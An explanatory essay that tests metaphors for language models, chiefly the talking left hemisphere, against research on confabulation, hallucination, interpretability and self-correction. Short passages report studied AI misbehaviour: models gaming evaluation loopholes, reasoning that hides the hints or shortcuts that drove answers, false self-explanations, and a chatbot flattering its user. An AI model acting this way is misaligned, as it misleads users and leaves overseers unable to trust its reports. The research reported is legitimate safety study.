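# Brain, Parrot, Autocomplete, Alien: Metaphors for Language Models and the Risks They Suggest

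## Language models, and how a comparison becomes a prediction

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Engineers make one by training a neural network, a very large web of adjustable numbers, to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. Then they train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Nothing in ordinary life works quite like this, so people explain language models by comparing them to something familiar, such as the half of the brain that produces speech, a phone's autocomplete, a parrot, a library or an alien mind.

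The comparison people use for a language model affects what they expect it to do. Someone who thinks of it as autocomplete will expect it to finish sentences, and will probably not expect it to break into a computer network. Someone who thinks of it as an alien mind might expect it to do that. These expectations are predictions that can turn out to be true or false.

### From the next word to the agent

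The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, and researchers still understand them poorly.

A language model's first training task is next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the task is to assign a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat on the", and suppose, to keep things small, that only five words could follow. The probabilities here are invented:

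| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| mat | 0.50 |
| floor | 0.20 |
| sofa | 0.15 |
| bed | 0.10 |
| roof | 0.05 |

In training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next in the text. If that word was "mat", the loss is −ln 0.50, about 0.7, and if it was "roof", the loss is −ln 0.05, about 3.0. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the actual word in that context, and moves on to the next position in the text.

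When someone uses the finished model, there is no right answer to compare with, and a separate rule picks a word from the table. A rule that always takes the most likely word gives "mat" every time. A rule that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities gives "roof" one time in twenty. Engineers can also make likely words even more likely with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, so "mat" rises to 0.77 and "roof" drops below 0.01. The chosen word joins the text and the calculation runs again. Because the output depends on the picking rule as well as the probabilities, a dull answer may come from the rule. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) therefore separates the probabilities that a model has learned from any one sample of its output.

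A model has to learn more to get good at predicting the next token than the loss figures suggest. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, one with 13 billion adjustable numbers and one with 175 billion. The large version gave the correct next token an only slightly higher probability, 17.7% compared with roughly 14%, but it got 94.2% of three-digit subtraction problems right, compared with 9.2% for the small version.

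After this first stage, a model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. To make it helpful, developers go on to post-training, in which they show the model instructions paired with good responses and reward successful results or answers that human raters prefer. Lin stresses that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not a removable filter on a neutral core. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models.

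Much of that extra computing goes into visible reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before giving its final answer. The model still produces this text by prediction, and each step it writes becomes part of the text it uses for the next prediction. A model subtracting 178 from 352 can therefore write down the units digit first and use it in later steps.

An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. Software around the model treats some of its output as commands (search for this, run that program), carries them out, and adds the results to the text. Then the model predicts again. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connected an early OpenAI coding model to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without these tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Every step is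 still next-token prediction, but the result is a series of actions, which can include deleting a file.

### What a metaphor carries over

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people understand most abstract things through metaphor. A metaphor explains one thing, the target, in terms of a more familiar thing, the source. In "time is money", money is the source and time is the target. In *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*, Lakoff and Johnson (1980) pointed out that such a metaphor has entailments. Money is a limited resource, and limited resources are valuable, so people who think of time as money also budget it, waste it and thank each other for it.

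The mapping is always partial. Lakoff and Johnson's *Metaphors We Live By* (1980, reissued in 2003) points out that, although we speak of time as money, nobody can get back the time they spend on a failed project, and there are no time banks. If everything carried over, time would literally be money. A metaphor also draws attention to some features of the target and away from others. People who think of an argument as a war notice attack and defence, and easily overlook that their opponent is giving up time to try to reach an understanding.

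Lakoff and Johnson thought that each metaphor hides more than it highlights, and that people need several inconsistent ones for any abstract idea. English, for example, treats ideas as plants, as money and as food. If they were right, we don't have to choose between the parrot and the alien just because nothing could be both, since each might be accurate in some way. But a catchy comparison usually comes without an explanation of where it fails. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026), a paper on metaphors for designing software, argues that a useful metaphor should make the differences between people and language models as obvious as the similarities.

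### Is a language model a calculator?

*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard form philosophers use for this kind of reasoning. If the source is like the target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, then the target has that feature too, or one like it. A licensed prediction is a conclusion of this kind about language models, which follows if the metaphor's likeness holds.

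Take "a language model is a calculator". The philosopher Mary Hesse laid out analogies in two columns, and the same layout works here:

| | Calculator | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Known likeness | Gives a quick answer to typed input | Gives a quick answer to typed input |
| Known likeness | Does work people used to do in their heads | Does work people used to do in their heads |
| Known difference | Engineers built the rules of arithmetic into it | Training on text set its weights |
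| Further feature | The answer is correct, and the same every time | *Predicted:* the answer is correct, and the same every time |

The last cell gives the prediction about ability that the calculator comparison supports, and that prediction failed. Any rule that picks words at random will give different answers to the same question. On correctness, the smaller GPT-3 got more than nine in ten three-digit subtractions wrong. Models are now much stronger, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists fabricated information and flawed code among their failures.

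The calculator comparison also predicts which dangers to expect. A calculator does harm when someone presses the wrong key or when people forget how to do sums, but it never does anything on its own. If a language model is a calculator, the dangers are careless users and fading skills. The same report cites early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, which gives some support to the prediction about fading skills. The assumption that a model never acts on its own was reasonable for a chatbot in 2022 but is wrong for an agent.

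The prediction about ability failed, even though the likenesses were real, because calculators owe their reliability to built-in rules, and those rules are one of the differences. A comparison supports a prediction when the shared features are relevant to the predicted one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of an analogy that worked. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds with a chemical structure similar to morphine's, and noticed that one of them made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that the drug might also dull pain, and it did. Thomas Reid's argument of 1785 was much weaker, though it listed more likenesses. Reid reasoned that the other planets may well have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons.

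Nobody has found an acceptable rule for telling good analogies from bad ones by their form alone. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Gentner (2025) calls the claims that people carry over from source to target "candidate inferences". People still have to check these claims against what they know, or can find out, about the target.

### Five questions and three verdicts

For any comparison, then, there are five things to ask:

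1. Who made it, and about which systems?
2. What likeness does it assert?
3. If the likeness holds, what follows about what language models can do?
4. What follows about how they could cause harm?
5. Did events bear those predictions out?

The answer to the last question is one of three verdicts. A prediction is *borne out* if the evidence agrees with it, *failed* if the evidence goes against it, and *too vague to test* if its supporters could have claimed any outcome as a success. Each verdict applies to a prediction rather than to the whole metaphor, because one comparison can be wrong about ability and half right about danger, as the calculator comparison was. The verdict also applies only to a particular kind of system at a particular time. Lin asks anyone who makes a claim about capability or risk to specify the deployed system, including its tools, and a verdict should be equally specific.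 A clear prediction about machines that nobody has built yet gets no verdict for now.

It matters who made a comparison because people tend to repeat famous phrases without the original qualifications. As Lin describes it, "stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of large models, their data and their social harms, and "bullshit generators" relied on a philosopher's technical sense of bullshit, which is indifference to truth. Other people then used the phrases as complete accounts of what language models are. Lin calls the result a folk theory, and adds that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the person giving it. Researchers have folk theories too. When a prediction fails, it is only fair to check whether the person who coined the metaphor made that prediction.

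### Barak's collection

By 2023, it seemed to Barak that new metaphors for AI were appearing every week. Barak's survey includes the parrot, a compressed image, a firm of management consultants, markets and bureaucracies, a genie, a machine obsessed with paperclips, a new species, and a monster called a shoggoth. They are good practice for applying the five questions.

The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG of the web" in the *New Yorker* in February 2023. He was comparing it to lossy compression, because a model is far smaller than the text it learned from and so keeps the gist but loses detail. Barak accepts this part of the comparison. But Chiang also asked how much use a blurry copy could be to people who still have the original. The implied prediction that it would be of little use failed quickly, since ChatGPT already had 100 million users when the article came out.

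Three months later Chiang proposed McKinsey, the consulting firm, as a metaphor for the risks of AI, because companies would buy AI to cut their costs. Barak objected that the big consulting firms together earn less than $30 billion a year, and that AI would be a disappointment if its effect were that small. This seems a little unfair, because Chiang's metaphor was about what companies would use AI for, and Barak was the one who drew a prediction about the size of its effect.

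The genie grants wishes to the letter and in the least helpful way possible. The comparison leads to the prediction that an AI system will satisfy the wording of its instructions, or whatever measure its developers train it on, without doing what people intended. Barak thought the comparison was reasonable, but he saw a familiar engineering problem with familiar solutions and doubted that it would prove insurmountable. Less than three years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that it had become more common for models to find loopholes in evaluations. The prediction about behaviour has therefore held up, at least in tests, though this doesn't show whether the familiar solutions are enough.

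The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an AI that wants only paperclips and uses up everything else, including people, to make them. Barak rather likes it as a picture of that scenario but thinks the scenario is unlikely, arguing that very intelligent systems will probably have many competing goals. That disagreement is about future machines and has not been settled.

The shoggoth, a shapeless creature from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, is the clearest case of a comparison too vague to test. Barak jokes that it is a perfect metaphor because "no one knows what Shoggoths are", so everyone can agree that AI is one without changing what they believe. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi have also called markets and democracies shoggoths.

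Barak also tested a favourite metaphor this way. Barak had argued that human learning is a better model for deep learning than statistics is. People learn best when easy lessons come before hard ones, so neural networks should benefit greatly from the same ordering, but Barak had yet to see a convincing demonstration that they do. Barak kept the metaphor but gave up that inference, which is probably the right way to treat most good metaphors. On this view, the most anyone can safely claim is that one aspect of AI resembles something else, or that certain systems do when people use them in a certain way.

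There are many other metaphors. For Making Science Public's *AI, LLMs and an explosion of metaphors*, a blogger asked ChatGPT and Claude for comparisons and had Claude sort them into fifteen categories. The comparisons included crystal balls, Swiss Army knives and Pandora's box, but not "bullshit engine".

### Brains and their rivals

Two of the comparisons that matter most in debates about risk liken a language model to a talking left hemisphere and to a brain with a part missing. The main rival comparisons are to software (autocomplete), an animal (the parrot), a figure from speculation and fiction (the alien), and institutions (libraries and markets). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the comparisons to institutions as a corrective to phrases like "artificial brain", which people hardly notice as metaphors even though they strongly shape what people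 expect.

People were calling computers electronic brains as early as 1950, and the nodes of a neural network are called "neurons" because biological neurons loosely inspired them. Like any metaphor, a comparison with the brain can fail because the two things differ in the relevant respect, but it can also fail because the belief about the brain is false.

Such beliefs make up folk neuroscience, the popular ideas about how the brain works, often simplified from real findings. Mind Hacks' *dinner table neuropsychology* (2012) describes a study by Paul Rodriguez, who collected everyday remarks and found that speakers often said "brain" where they could have said "mind", and described brain states as causing mental ones. Such talk is persuasive, perhaps more than it should be. *Neuromyths in Education* cites an experiment in which people judged a poor explanation to be better when it included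 irrelevant neuroscience.

Education does little to protect people from false beliefs about the brain. *Taking an educational psychology course improves neuroscience literacy* reports a Brazilian survey in which 59% of respondents with college degrees believed that people use only 10% of the brain. In a British survey of trainee teachers, 60% believed in hemispheric dominance, the idea that some people are left-brained and others right-brained.

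## The language model as a talking left hemisphere

In most people, the left hemisphere of the brain produces speech. When surgeons disconnected the two hemispheres in a small number of patients with epilepsy, the patients still spoke fluently, but they sometimes gave confident explanations of their own behaviour that were completely wrong. Chatbots are also fluent and sometimes confidently wrong, so several writers have suggested that a language model is something like a left hemisphere on its own. This comparison has better scientific support than the belief in left-brained and right-brained people, although both draw heavily on the same experiments.

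### The chicken and the shovel

The hemispheres communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a thick bundle of nerve fibres. Cutting it can stop a seizure from spreading across the brain. In the 1960s, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga began testing people who had undergone this operation, working with Roger Sperry and others. He looked back on the work in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998).

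The tests depend on the brain's crossed wiring. Each hemisphere receives what lies on the opposite side of the point a person is looking at, and controls the fingers of the opposite hand. A researcher can therefore show a picture to a single hemisphere by flashing it to one side of that point. Patients easily named pictures that went to the left hemisphere. When a picture went to the right hemisphere, they said they had seen nothing, but they could easily point to a similar object.

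Gazzaniga and a colleague, Joseph LeDoux, wanted to know how a patient would explain an action that the silent right hemisphere had started. They flashed a picture of a chicken's claw to one patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, and asked him to pick matching cards. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel, the correct match for the snow scene. Then they asked him why he had picked those cards.

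The left hemisphere controlled speech but had received no information about the snow, so the accurate answer about the shovel would have been "I don't know". *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014) reports that the patient instead said, "Oh, that's simple", and explained that the claw went with the chicken and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

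His explanation was a good one, given what he knew. He could see his hand pointing at a shovel, he knew about the claw, and he found a story that connected them. Other tests had similar results. When researchers flashed a patient's right hemisphere an instruction to stand up, he stood and explained that he wanted a drink. *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism* (Marinsek and Gazzaniga, 2016) describes a patient who received the word "smile" in one hemisphere and "face" in the other, and drew a smiling face. Asked why, he replied, "What do you want, a sad face?"

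Gazzaniga attributes these stories to what he calls the interpreter, a process in the left hemisphere that searches for causes and supplies an explanation with or without evidence. The interpreter also seems to affect memory. In recognition tests, patients' left hemispheres produced many false reports of things that fitted the scene but had not been in it, while their right hemispheres were more accurate.

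A guessing game shows the same tendency. A light appears at random, 80% of the time at the top of a screen and 20% at the bottom. Anyone who always guesses "top" will be right 80% of the time, and rats learn to do roughly this. People look for a pattern and are right only 68% of the time, the expected score for guessing "top" on a random 80% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). According to Scientific American, the right hemisphere behaves like the rats and the left hemisphere looks for the pattern.

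A language model can do either, depending on the rule that picks its words. It plays this game like a right hemisphere if it always picks the most likely word, and like a left one if it uses the random rule. Changing this setting presumably doesn't change which hemisphere the model resembles overall.

### McGilchrist's two kinds of attention

The psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist (2026), in *Boyle Lecture 2026*, makes a much bigger claim about the hemispheres, developed earlier in *The Master and His Emissary* (2009). He argues that they differ in how they attend to the world. He rejects the popular view that the left side handles language and reason and the right side pictures and emotion, because both sides take part in everything. A bird needs narrow, precise attention to pick out a seed from gravel, and broad, open attention to watch for predators. On his theory, the left hemisphere specialises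 in narrow attention, which is good for grasping and using things, and the right in broad attention, which is good for understanding them.

McGilchrist compares the left hemisphere's world to a map, which is simplified, familiar, certain, and useful because it leaves so much out. The right hemisphere's world is the landscape itself, where everything is unique and has a context. Trouble comes when people mistake the map for the landscape, and McGilchrist thinks the modern West does this constantly.

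McGilchrist says that the left hemisphere's realm, like AI, is "self-referring and hermetic", and that both carry out procedures quickly without understanding them. In an earlier essay for First Things, *Resist the Machine Apocalypse*, he says that AI could be seen as replicating the left hemisphere's functions across the globe. He adds that without the right hemisphere to rely on, the left denies obvious facts and "makes stuff up".

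The writer Kenan Malik objected in 2013 that the neuroscience adds very little to this theory. If "left-hemisphere thinking" is only a label for a narrow, abstract style of thought, we can argue about that style without mentioning brains. Otherwise, McGilchrist needs to explain how one half of the brain could take over a civilisation. Malik also quotes the philosopher Owen Flanagan, who thought that scientists did not understand hemispheric differences well enough to support such claims. McGilchrist wrote a long reply, which Malik published with a further response in *Split Brain, Split Views* (Malik, 2013).

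Malik's objection also applies to the claims about AI. McGilchrist already describes the left hemisphere as a sort of machine that manipulates tokens and follows procedures, so it is hardly surprising that machines resemble it. The claim that AI performs well without understanding is also too vague to test, because any success can count as mere procedure.

McGilchrist says that the right hemisphere understands metaphor and the left takes things literally, so a left hemisphere in software should be bad at metaphors. This prediction failed in a test that Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2024) reported in *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*. Judges who didn't know that a machine had written some of the interpretations preferred those of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to those of college students.

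### What the science supports

Some functions do depend more on one side of the brain. Damage to the left hemisphere impairs language far more than damage to the right, and according to Scientific American, most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even rudimentary language. One exception is J.W., a patient who began to speak from the right hemisphere 13 years after surgery.

None of this makes anyone left-brained. In *An Evaluation of the Left-Brain vs. Right-Brain Hypothesis*, Nielsen, Zielinski and colleagues (2013) looked for such people in brain scans of about 1,000 children and young adults. They measured how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together while each person lay at rest. Some networks, including those for language, had stronger connections on the left, and others, including some for attention, had stronger connections on the right. But people with one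 strongly left-sided network were no more likely than others to have a left-sided brain overall. The finding counts against sorting people into left-brained and right-brained personalities, but not against the comparison with language models, which only requires particular functions to be on particular sides.

The more important dispute is about what split-brain patients can see and report. In the classic account, the left hemisphere cannot see what appears on the left, and only the left hand can respond to it. *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (Pinto and colleagues, 2017) found that patients could report the presence and position of an object anywhere in their field of view, with either hand or in words. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review whose many contributors include Pinto, suggests that patients who once said they saw "nothing"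 may have meant that they could not identify what was there.

Nobody is sure how the information gets across. The surgery leaves deeper connections intact, each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, and one hemisphere may pick up cues from tiny movements the other produces. *Visual integration across fixation*, a later study of one of Pinto's patients, found that automatic processing stayed split while deliberate processing seemed unified. de Haan and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot yet settle whether a split brain contains one conscious subject or two.

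The story about the chicken shed probably still holds. Patients who can tell that something appeared on the left still have great difficulty naming it, so the man who chose the shovel could easily have lacked the fact he needed to explain his choice. But the evidence comes from very few patients, who differ from one another.

Healthy people also invent reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right more than three times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, the shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned their position. So comparing a language model to a person explaining a choice would support much the same prediction as the left-hemisphere comparison, without using neuroscience.

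### The left hemisphere in the clinic and at the party

In *Hallucination or Confabulation*, written for a medical audience, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) observed that when damage to the right hemisphere leaves the left dominant, patients can become literal-minded and over-optimistic about themselves, and may make things up. They compared this to a language model, which takes in more information than any human could and may state falsehoods with confidence. They proposed that a human check the model's output, supplying context and judgement as the right hemisphere does. They also expected developers to connect several specialised models, as evolution had connected specialised parts of the brain.

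The psychologist W. Keith Campbell, in *Intelligence, Large Language Models, and the Left Hemisphere*, came to the idea in 2026 through long arguments with chatbots. They gave better answers than most graduate students, but they also invented things and could switch theoretical outlook in an instant. Campbell compares this to talking with a "disembodied left hemisphere", and then with a charming psychopath at a party, whose stories are fun but need checking. (Campbell also mentions a psychological theory that divides the self into a narrative and an experiential mode, a relative of the division between fast and slow thinking.)

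Campbell tried the analogy on a chatbot, which called it the work of a genius. When Campbell told it to stop flattering, it said the analogy was decent but only an analogy. The second answer was better, but it was also the kind of answer Campbell had just asked for.

The patient and the psychopath are different models of the same fault. The man with the shovel believed his story, while a psychopath at a party may know that the story is false. Campbell mentions research linking psychopathy to an imbalance between the hemispheres, but warns against making much of it, having once run a similar test on narcissism with unstable results. If a language model is like the patient, asking it to be honest won't help much, because dishonesty isn't the problem. If it is like the psychopath, we should worry about whether it is sincere.

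### Hallucination, confabulation or a guess

People usually say that a language model "hallucinates" when it presents a false statement as fact. In medicine, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. Smith and colleagues object that a language model has no sensory experience to go wrong. They prefer "confabulation", a false account that someone gives without intending to deceive or knowing that it is false. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, agrees that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception, and would divide confabulations into ordinary and delusional ones.

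Doctors use "confabulation" for several conditions, including dementia and the memory disorder Wernicke-Korsakoff syndrome, so applying the word to language models does not require comparing them to the left hemisphere. The blogger Beren, who argued for the term in 2023, mentioned split-brain patients but began with amnesia. A patient with amnesia who is asked about a forgotten event may invent a plausible story. Beren thought language models did the same because, in their training, questions that called for a fact were followed by the fact and never by an admission of ignorance.

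Smith and colleagues suggest instead that a model's false statements probably come from the random element in its output. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model without that randomness may still give a false answer, and will then give the same one every time.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* builds this distinction into its definition of "confabulation", which covers only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail could have changed them. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets may sometimes name the correct variant and sometimes a different one. The method is to ask the same question many times, group the answers by meaning, and measure how spread out they are. Ten answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of 0, while an even split between two meanings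 gives ln 2, or about 0.69, which is a warning sign. The method misses errors that come from a learned common misconception, because the model will repeat the same wrong answer all ten times and score 0.

*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist* finds that language models and patients who confabulate behave alike, since both fill gaps and keep the story coherent, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. That seems right, and it means that we can't work out what to fix from the word "confabulation" alone.

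Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain the errors without reference to the brain. Their argument has two stages. The first is that some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from many examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model trained to predict the next token should get at least about a fifth of the birthdays wrong. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

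The other stage comes afterwards. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points more, on average, than admitting ignorance, so developers who train models to score well on these tests train them to guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold, *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. If a model is 60% confident, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it does better to respond "I don't know." At 90% confidence, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer.

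Each word for the error suggests its own cause and remedy:

| Word | Where the error comes from | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Perception without a stimulus | Correcting what the system perceives |
| Confabulation | Filling a gap without noticing it | Supplying the missing fact, or an outside check |
| Guess | Training and tests that do not reward "I don't know" | Making a wrong answer cost more than no answer |

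Along with the Kalai paper, OpenAI published results for two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer only 1% of the time, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the time, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model scores higher if only right answers count, but most people would rather use the newer one. The results show that a model can make far fewer false statements without getting more answers right, but they don't isolate the effect of scoring, because the two models differ in other ways too.

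"Confabulation" is therefore a better description than "hallucination", but explaining the errors by how models are trained and tested is more useful than either word. Beren gave much of this explanation in 2023.

### Do models invent their explanations?

If a language model resembles the man with the shovel, its accounts of its own behaviour should be plausible stories with little connection to the real causes. Researchers can test this prediction by looking inside a model.

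In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers. They built a simplified copy of the network out of parts that people can label, traced which parts contributed to an answer, and checked the results by turning the corresponding parts of the original up or down. They found that the model planned ahead when writing verse, and that it used two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, while the other worked out the last digit exactly, since a 6 and a 9 always give a number ending in 5. Together the paths gave 95.

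When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, add the tens. But the model had used a different method.

This closely resembles the chicken shed case, but the cause must be different. The patient had lost a connection between two parts of the brain, whereas no connection was cut in the model. The model probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add by predicting the results of sums, and nothing in its training required the explanation to match the method.

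A model's account of its reasoning matters more for answers that people might question than for sums. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model's visible reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

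They also trained a model in six settings that rewarded following an incorrect hint. It learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that after a training run accidentally penalised a model for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning, the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

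Leaving out a hint differs from inventing an explanation like the chicken shed, because visible reasoning can be accurate and still omit what decided the answer. The models also sometimes mentioned the hint, so self-explanations are not always invented. For the models tested, the results support the more modest prediction that a model's explanation often fails to give the real cause.

### Do models have any access to their own states?

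The man with the shovel gave a wrong explanation because the speaking half of his brain had no access to what the other half had seen. If models explain themselves badly for the same reason, they should have no access to their own internal states, and anything they say about those states should be guesswork.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a mechanism that counts against this. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit, active by default, that makes it decline to answer questions about people. When the name is familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that respond to known people switch the circuit off, and the model answers. With an invented name, Michael Batkin, the circuit stays on and the model says it doesn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model confidently stated that he played chess.

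So the network carries a signal about whether it has information on something, and the signal affects its output. Some false statements seem to occur when the signal is wrong. For instance, a name may be familiar from the training data even though the network lacks the particular fact someone asked for.

That signal can work even if the model can't report on it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether Claude models could report concepts planted in them. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best strength and place in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never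 claimed to notice an injected thought.

Twenty percent is a low success rate, but it is too high to be explained by guessing, given how many concepts the model could have named. In some cases the model reported something unusual before it had written any word connected with the concept, so it can't have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

Another of Lindsey's experiments closely resembles the test with the shovel. Lindsey put an irrelevant word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation, as if the model had written it, and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for choosing it.

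The left-hemisphere comparison would lead us to expect the made-up reason, but not the model's usual behavior. A split-brain patient who stood up because of an instruction given to his right hemisphere said that he wanted a drink, whereas the model usually disowned a word it had not produced, apparently by consulting its earlier activity. The prediction that models have no access to their own states therefore failed as an absolute claim. But their access in 2025 was narrow and unreliable, and nobody should trust a model's account of its inner workings without other evidence.

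### Words before pictures

The right hemisphere is better at many visual tasks. In one that Scientific American describes, patients judged whether an illusory rectangle was fat or thin. Both hemispheres could do it, but when the researchers drew outlines around the openings that created the illusion, only the right hemisphere could still do it. If a language model is a left hemisphere, it should be much better with words than with pictures.

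In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models got 96% to 98% of them right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and slight variations of a question, their average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text.

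The prediction holds even for the best models of late 2026, though the gap appears mainly in questions that nearly anyone can answer. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it doesn't show how often models misread pictures in ordinary use. A simpler reason to expect the gap is that developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, and a system usually does best at what it has been trained on most.

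### Can anything reject a bad explanation?

Marinsek and colleagues propose that the left hemisphere produces explanations, while the right hemisphere detects conflicts and rejects bad explanations. In one experiment they review, people with damage to the right hemisphere read two sentences that only made sense together, one of which was misleading on its own. When the misleading sentence came first, the patients tended to stick with the wrong interpretation. In another experiment, only patients with right-hemisphere damage kept overestimating what they could do with a paralysed limb immediately after trying and failing.

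They also describe a woman who believed that her left arm belonged to her mother. When doctors put cold water in her left ear, which increases activity in the right hemisphere, she recognised the arm as her own for up to two hours. On this picture, the left hemisphere cannot correct itself, and we would expect the same of a language model. Someone or something else would have to correct it, which is why Smith and colleagues gave the job to a human.

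There was good evidence for this in 2023. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to primary-school maths problems, without telling it which were wrong. Its score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two, because it replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

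Less than two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model that did better. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a version called R1-Zero, which learned by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer could check. It was rewarded for correct answers in the required format, and nobody showed it how to check its work. During training, its visible reasoning grew longer, and it began to stop, go back over earlier steps and try other approaches. Its score on a difficult maths competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Not all of that improvement came from self-correction, but the model did learn to correct itself without a second hemisphere, which the comparison rules out.

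An agent can also correct its errors by running a program, reading the error message and trying again. So the prediction that models cannot correct their errors looked sound for GPT-4 on its own, but has failed for later models. The comparison with brain anatomy was misleading here, because an adult who loses the region that rejects bad explanations has a lasting injury, whereas developers can train a single network both to propose an answer and to check it. Models still miss some of their own mistakes, and a network checking its own answer may miss a mistake for the same reason it made it.

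### A fluent bluffer

The left-hemisphere comparison suggests a danger that people will believe false statements from a machine because they are well-worded. This has happened. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a customer after the airline's chatbot invented a refund rule. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for an A$440,000 report to the Australian government that contained nonexistent academic sources and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

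Smith and colleagues, like Campbell, advise keeping a human in charge of decisions and checking the machine's output against a reliable source, which is sensible advice for dealing with a bluffer. Campbell adds that we should not fall in love with the machine.

Their comparison leaves out systems that act. Smith and colleagues listed "motivation for power" among the far-fetched ideas that come from treating language models as human, and Campbell's psychopath does nothing worse than tell stories at a party. This was a reasonable simplification for a chatbot in 2023. But while a false statement does harm only if somebody believes it, an agent can do harm directly, for example by deleting the wrong files.

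Besides producing speech, a real left hemisphere moves the right hand, and grasping is central to McGilchrist's account of it. McGilchrist describes AI as possibly the left hemisphere's greatest push yet "towards its goal of unlimited power", but the power-seekers here are people and their culture, with AI as their tool. First Things accordingly lists surveillance, lost skills and lost jobs among the dangers and says that humans must stay in control of their machines, but it does not consider how an AI system might come to pursue ends of its own.

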